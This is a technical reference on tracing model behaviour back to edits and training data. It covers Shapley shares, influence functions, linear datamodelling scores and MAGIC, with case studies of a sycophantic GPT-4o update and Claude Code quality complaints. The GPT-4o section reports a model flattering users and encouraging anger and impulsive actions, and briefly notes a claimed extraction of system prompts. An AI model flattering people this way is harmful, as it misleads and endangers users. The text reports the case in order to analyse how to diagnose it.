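$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq K\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

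where $v(S)$ is the share of training runs that flag the message when the version contains the edits in $S$. The shares always add up to the total change. The table compares them with the simpler tests, again with a threshold of 1.5:

| Amounts added to the score | Edit | Effect when made alone | Effect when removed from the full version | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 1 | A or B | none | message no longer flagged | 1/2 |
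| A 2, B 2 | A or B | message flagged | none | 1/2 |
| A 1, B 0.6, C 0.6 | A | none | message no longer flagged | 2/3 |
| A 1, B 0.6, C 0.6 | B or C | none | none | 1/6 |

The first two rows have the same shares, but undoing A fixes the problem in one and has no effect in the other. Shapley shares are a reasonable convention for dividing credit or blame, but engineers who want to know which edit to undo need the removal test. Computing exact shares also requires testing all $2^k$ versions, though averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate.

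### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as several combined changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

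OpenAI had tested the changes individually and then evaluated the combined model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) as a quick remedy. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

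OpenAI's explanation developed over the following days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. Willison, in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, calls this first statement "relatively thin" and quotes its diagnosis that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May gave an "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy.

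This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Restoring the old version undid all the changes at once, which suggests that the new model caused the problem but not which change was responsible. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward signal, or with the same changes and a different random seed. The company also wasn't specifically testing for sycophancy when it tested the changes individually, so one of them might have caused the problem alone.

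Fortune (2025) reports that the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, so the prompts could differ even if the original had not caused it. Running the same model with each prompt would have tested whether the original prompt was the cause, using much less compute than retraining.

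### The complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for about six weeks that its work had become worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the underlying model weights were not affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

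| Change | Active | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Instruction to keep responses short | 16 to 20 April | no deterioration in several weeks of testing |

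Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's own use and evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems.

The evidence is strongest for the second change. It contained a bug that deleted old reasoning on every later turn of the session instead of once, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, but they could then trace the behaviour to particular lines of code, as with the hand-written filter. Anthropic says only that it believes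 the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

Anthropic found the problem with the third change by deleting lines of the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when the prompt included the instruction on length. When many lines are tested on several evaluations, one drop of that size could occur by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. Chance is less likely, though, because both models showed the same drop. The company also writes that the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it with a different prompt might have shown no drop.

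The tests had already shown that the lower reasoning effort slightly reduced quality, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. It reversed the decision because users said they preferred the higher setting. The lower setting almost certainly made responses worse, but the share of complaints it caused is unknown. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. If they were the only causes, complaints should have fallen that week, at least among users who had installed the fix, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to check this.

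## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

If a filter was trained on 20,000 messages, engineers could change its training set in 20,000 ways just by leaving out one message. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if engineers removed particular training examples or weighted them differently. It could help them find which training messages led the filter to flag the message about the seat.

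### Leave-one-out retraining

In leave-one-out retraining, engineers remove one example, train the model again, and record the change in its answer to a chosen input, called the query. Testing every message this way takes 20,000 training runs, even with one seed each.

One run per message is also far too few. Suppose leaving out a certain message raises the chance that the filter lets the query through from 60% to 60.1%. Detecting this change takes about 3.8 million runs with the message and as many without it, by the formula for single answers in the previous section. *RL-IF* (2026) faced the same problem in reinforcement learning and instead removed groups of 4,096 training records at a time.

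### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern classifiers. Let $J(w)$ be the average loss on $N$ training examples and $w^*$ the parameters at which it is lowest. Let $g_z$ be the gradient (the list of slopes) of the loss on the training example $z$, and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on the query, both at $w^*$. The estimate then takes four steps:

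1. At the lowest point, every slope of the average loss is zero, so $\nabla J(w^*) = 0$.
2. Reduce the weight of $z$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Training now minimises $J(w) - \varepsilon\, loss_z(w)$, whose gradient at $w^*$ is $-\varepsilon g_z$, so $w^*$ is no longer the lowest point.
3. Moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta$, where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes the curvature of the average loss. The new lowest point is where this cancels $-\varepsilon g_z$, so $\Delta \approx \varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$.
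4. Leaving $z$ out completely corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/N$. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives

$$\text{change in the query's loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\; g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

If the result is positive, the example was helping with the query. Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so they tend to have more influence. The inverse curvature accounts for the other examples by reducing the parameter change most in directions where their loss would rise most steeply.

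We can check the formula on a model that consists of one number fitted to 100 ratings by squared error. That number is the average rating, say 3. If we leave out a rating of 5, the formula predicts that the average will fall by 0.02, and it actually falls by 0.0202. The formula can be much less accurate when there are very few examples. In the earlier least-squares example, it predicts that leaving out the point at 6 moves the boundary from 0.48 to 0.31, but refitting moves it to 0.

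For a large network, $H$ is far too big to invert. Koh and Liang approximate $H^{-1}g_q$ once per query and multiply the result by each training gradient. They tested the formula on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For one misclassified image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

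The curvature turned out to be essential. When the task was to tell 1s from 7s, many of the training images that made a test image of a 7 harder to recognise were themselves 7s, but ignoring the curvature made every training 7 look helpful.

### What the estimate measures in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction, and that training has reached its single lowest point. The loss of a deep network has many low points and flat directions, and engineers usually stop training before it settles at one of those points. They make $H$ invertible by adding a positive constant to the curvature, a step called damping.

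After Basu and colleagues reported that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to match retraining, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula starts from the trained network, while retraining starts from new random parameters. |
| Proximity | Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values. |
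| Non-convergence | Further training would change the network even if no example were missing. |
| Linearisation | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line. |
| Solver | The program only approximates the inverse curvature. |

The top three caused most of the mismatch on every task they tried, from simple classification to language modelling. The other two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula is usually accurate, but for a different question from the one people had been asking. It approximates the parameters that minimise

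$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f_w(x_i), f_{w^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\, loss_z(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w^s\rVert^2,$$

where $w^s$ stands for the trained parameters, $D$ for the change in the network's predictions and $\lambda$ for the damping. In words, the trained network partly unlearns $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets its estimates for large language models in the same way. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but engineers who plan to retrain from scratch need the answer to the original question.

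Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more favourable interpretation. They compare influence functions with unrolled differentiation, which follows one training run step by step and calculates how a slightly lower weight on $z$ would have changed the final parameters. They prove that over a long run with suitably shrinking steps, this calculation approaches the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof works even if the loss has no single lowest point, but it assumes that training ends at a local minimum, that the loss on $z$ doesn't slope along the flat directions there, and that the curvature in other directions isn't arbitrarily close to zero. In a small network for predicting properties of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of 90% late in training.

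### The linear datamodelling score

Because single examples have such small effects, researchers usually test attribution methods on groups. The standard measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which they compute as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for instance with half of the examples in each.
2. Train on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the resulting outputs for the query.
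3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the true one. Researchers usually average the score over many queries.

The LDS ignores scale, so a method whose predictions are all ten times too large can still score 1. It also tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) considers four groups of examples and a behaviour that appears only if training includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a method that treats them alike gives each the same score. Adding these scores gives the same prediction for groups 1 and 2 as for groups 1 and 3, although only the second pair produces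 the behaviour.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that methods which better match the results of leave-one-out retraining are not necessarily better at retrieving the relevant training documents, partly because those results are noisy.

### Predicting the whole distribution of outputs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how leaving out training examples would change the distribution of outputs over training runs. They train networks with different seeds, estimate how each network's output would shift, and compare the shifted outputs with the original ones. They measure the changes in mean and variance, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs of one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other.

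Suppose every training run gives the message about the seat a score of 1.5, below the threshold of 2. If a certain group of examples is removed from the training data, half of the runs give it 0.5 and the other half 2.5. The mean is still 1.5, but half of the filters now flag the message. Attribution based on the mean would miss this change, whereas the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of scores is 1.

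In an experiment on handwritten digits, influence functions predicted that removing certain training images would change the variance considerably and the mean very little. Retraining without those images confirmed the prediction.

The team also trained 50 networks on each of 20 random subsets that left out 10% of the data, then ranked the subsets by mean, by variance and by Wasserstein distance. To compare two rankings, they added up how many places the subsets would have to move to turn one into the other. The total for the mean and variance rankings was 129.7 on the concrete task and 106.3 on the digits. Two random rankings would differ by 133 on average, so the effect on the mean was little help in finding the subsets that affected the variance. The mean and Wasserstein rankings were much more alike, with totals of 27.4 on the concrete task and 32.2 on the digits. Of the attribution methods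 the team scored, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

They also returned to leave-one-out retraining on the concrete task. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of leaving out one example was close to 0 with single runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining works but is noisy. This is good evidence for a small network, but few engineers could train a large network hundreds of times for each example.

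### Fixing the randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the opposite approach and predict how one particular training run would have turned out with different data. Let $f$ be the output after training and $\hat{f}$ the prediction. For a given set of training data, the expected squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f}-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

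A better method can reduce the first term, but the variance comes from the seeds and no attribution to data can explain it. With the starting parameters, the order of the examples and all other random choices fixed, the variance is zero. The output then depends only on the weight $v_i$ of each training example, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom predict

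$$\hat{f}(v) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (v_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i},$$

where $f(\mathbf{1})$ is the output with all the data. They calculate the derivatives exactly, by going backwards through the saved steps of the run and adding up how much each example's weight mattered at each step.

They tested the method by removing random groups, each containing 1% of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it achieved an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it achieved 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The losses it predicted were also close to the actual losses. The score fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation became less accurate.

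The gap to the other methods is partly because they try to predict the average over seeds, whereas the test was about one run. The results also depend on smooth training, in which a small change in the weights has a small and regular effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, as Summers and Dinneen's experiments with a one-bit change showed. To make it smooth, engineers may have to modify the procedure or train for a few hundred steps first. If they train first, they can attribute behaviour only to the data used after those steps.

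Each query needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, each calculation took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so 10,000 queries would take more than three months.

### Noise in the score and errors in the method

A low LDS can come from a poor attribution method or from noise in the retraining that is supposed to provide the right answer. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate the two. Let $\lambda$ now be the variance of the output between seeds divided by its variance between subsets. If researchers average $R$ runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is $\rho$ will score only

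$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

To measure $\lambda$, they trained an image classifier 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, and two language models 20 times on each of 400 halves of their data. The last three columns follow from the formula with $\rho = 1$:

| Task | $\lambda$ | Best possible score, 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
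| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the random seed caused more than three times as much variance as the choice of which half of the data to train on. With one training run per subset, even a perfect method would therefore score below 0.5.

Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from the differences between runs on the same subset and correct for it. With this correction, two runs per subset were enough to estimate the usual five-run score, with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias that arises when there are few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the bias correction gave as accurate a score as 96 without it.

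Attribution scores are also noisy, partly because they come from one trained network, and averaging over several networks reduces this noise. It can mislead engineers who use the scores, whereas noise in the retraining only makes a method look worse. Even without noise, a method may be inaccurate. On WikiText-2, an efficient version of influence functions averaged over ten networks scored 0.464 with five retraining runs per subset. A perfect method would have scored about 0.96, so retraining noise explains very little of the shortfall.

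The same figures show why single examples are so difficult. If the effects of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images added up, the variance between random halves would be 12,500 times the variance between the effects of single images, so the noise relative to those effects would be 12,500 times larger than in the table. Even a perfect method would then need about 14,000 runs per image to reach a score of 0.5.

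Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for errors in methods that follow the training run, such as unrolled differentiation. They removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the result with the prediction. The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Existing formulas assume the plain rule from the start of this reference, but most modern models use AdamW, which also takes earlier gradients into account and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deriving the formula for AdamW improved the rank correlation in every setting, including these:

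| Model and data | Step size | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

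The correct formula still predicted poorly when the steps were large. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step's response as a straight line. This error grows with the step size and accumulates until the end of the run, so attribution is less reliable for examples used early in training than for those used late. Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the error without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so engineers could use them to identify unreliable scores.

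### When the model affects its later training data

The methods described so far assume that removing an example leaves the other data unchanged. This assumption fails if a model's answers influence the data it learns from next, as in reinforcement learning or when a filter learns from users' reports.

Suppose the engineers want to know how one training example, a threat in a new spelling, affected the final filter. If they leave it out and keep all later data fixed, the final filter becomes slightly worse at catching that spelling. But without that example, the filter would have let more such threats through. Users would have reported them, and those reports might have made the final filter better. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the calculation with fixed later data "replay", and gives an example in which replay has the opposite sign to the full effect, which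 includes changes to the later data.

Rege proves that replay can't determine the full effect in general, even if engineers know the original probability of every possible sequence of later data and what replay would give for each. Engineers can recover the effect from logged data if the model influences later data only through actions with known probabilities, and if the original model had some chance of taking every action the changed model might take. A filter that always blocks messages above its threshold doesn't meet the second condition. It had no chance of delivering those messages, so the log contains no user reports about them.

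### One example, a group of examples and one answer

A high influence score for one example is a good reason to check its label, but weak evidence that a retrained filter would behave differently without it. If training is smooth and the engineers have recorded the random choices made during it, they can use MAGIC to estimate the example's effect on that run. The published tests of MAGIC removed groups of examples rather than single ones, though its straight-line approximation should be most accurate for such a small change. The example's average effect over new runs will usually be too small to measure.

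Testing groups of messages is more promising. The engineers could train several filters without the 500 messages with the highest scores, and the same number without 500 random messages. They need the random comparison because removing any 500 messages changes some answers. They would still need this test if the LDS were high, because the LDS is measured on random groups, while the 500 messages with the highest scores may include many near-copies. The effects of near-copies don't simply add up, just as the effects of two edits don't when either edit is sufficient alone.

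To explain one answer, the engineers also need to know the size of the effect. If the message about the seat scores 2.1 and the threshold is 2, removing the group changes the answer only if the score falls by at least 0.1. A method that only ranks groups correctly can't show whether the score will fall that far. Across new training runs, removing the group changes the probability of the answer, and confirming that change can take hundreds of runs.

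For the filter already in use, the engineers may need only one run. They repeat its training with the same random choices but give the 500 messages a weight of zero, then check whether the answer changes. But if training isn't smooth, removing 500 unrelated messages might also change the answer, so they should repeat the run with several random groups of 500 before concluding that the messages they picked caused it.
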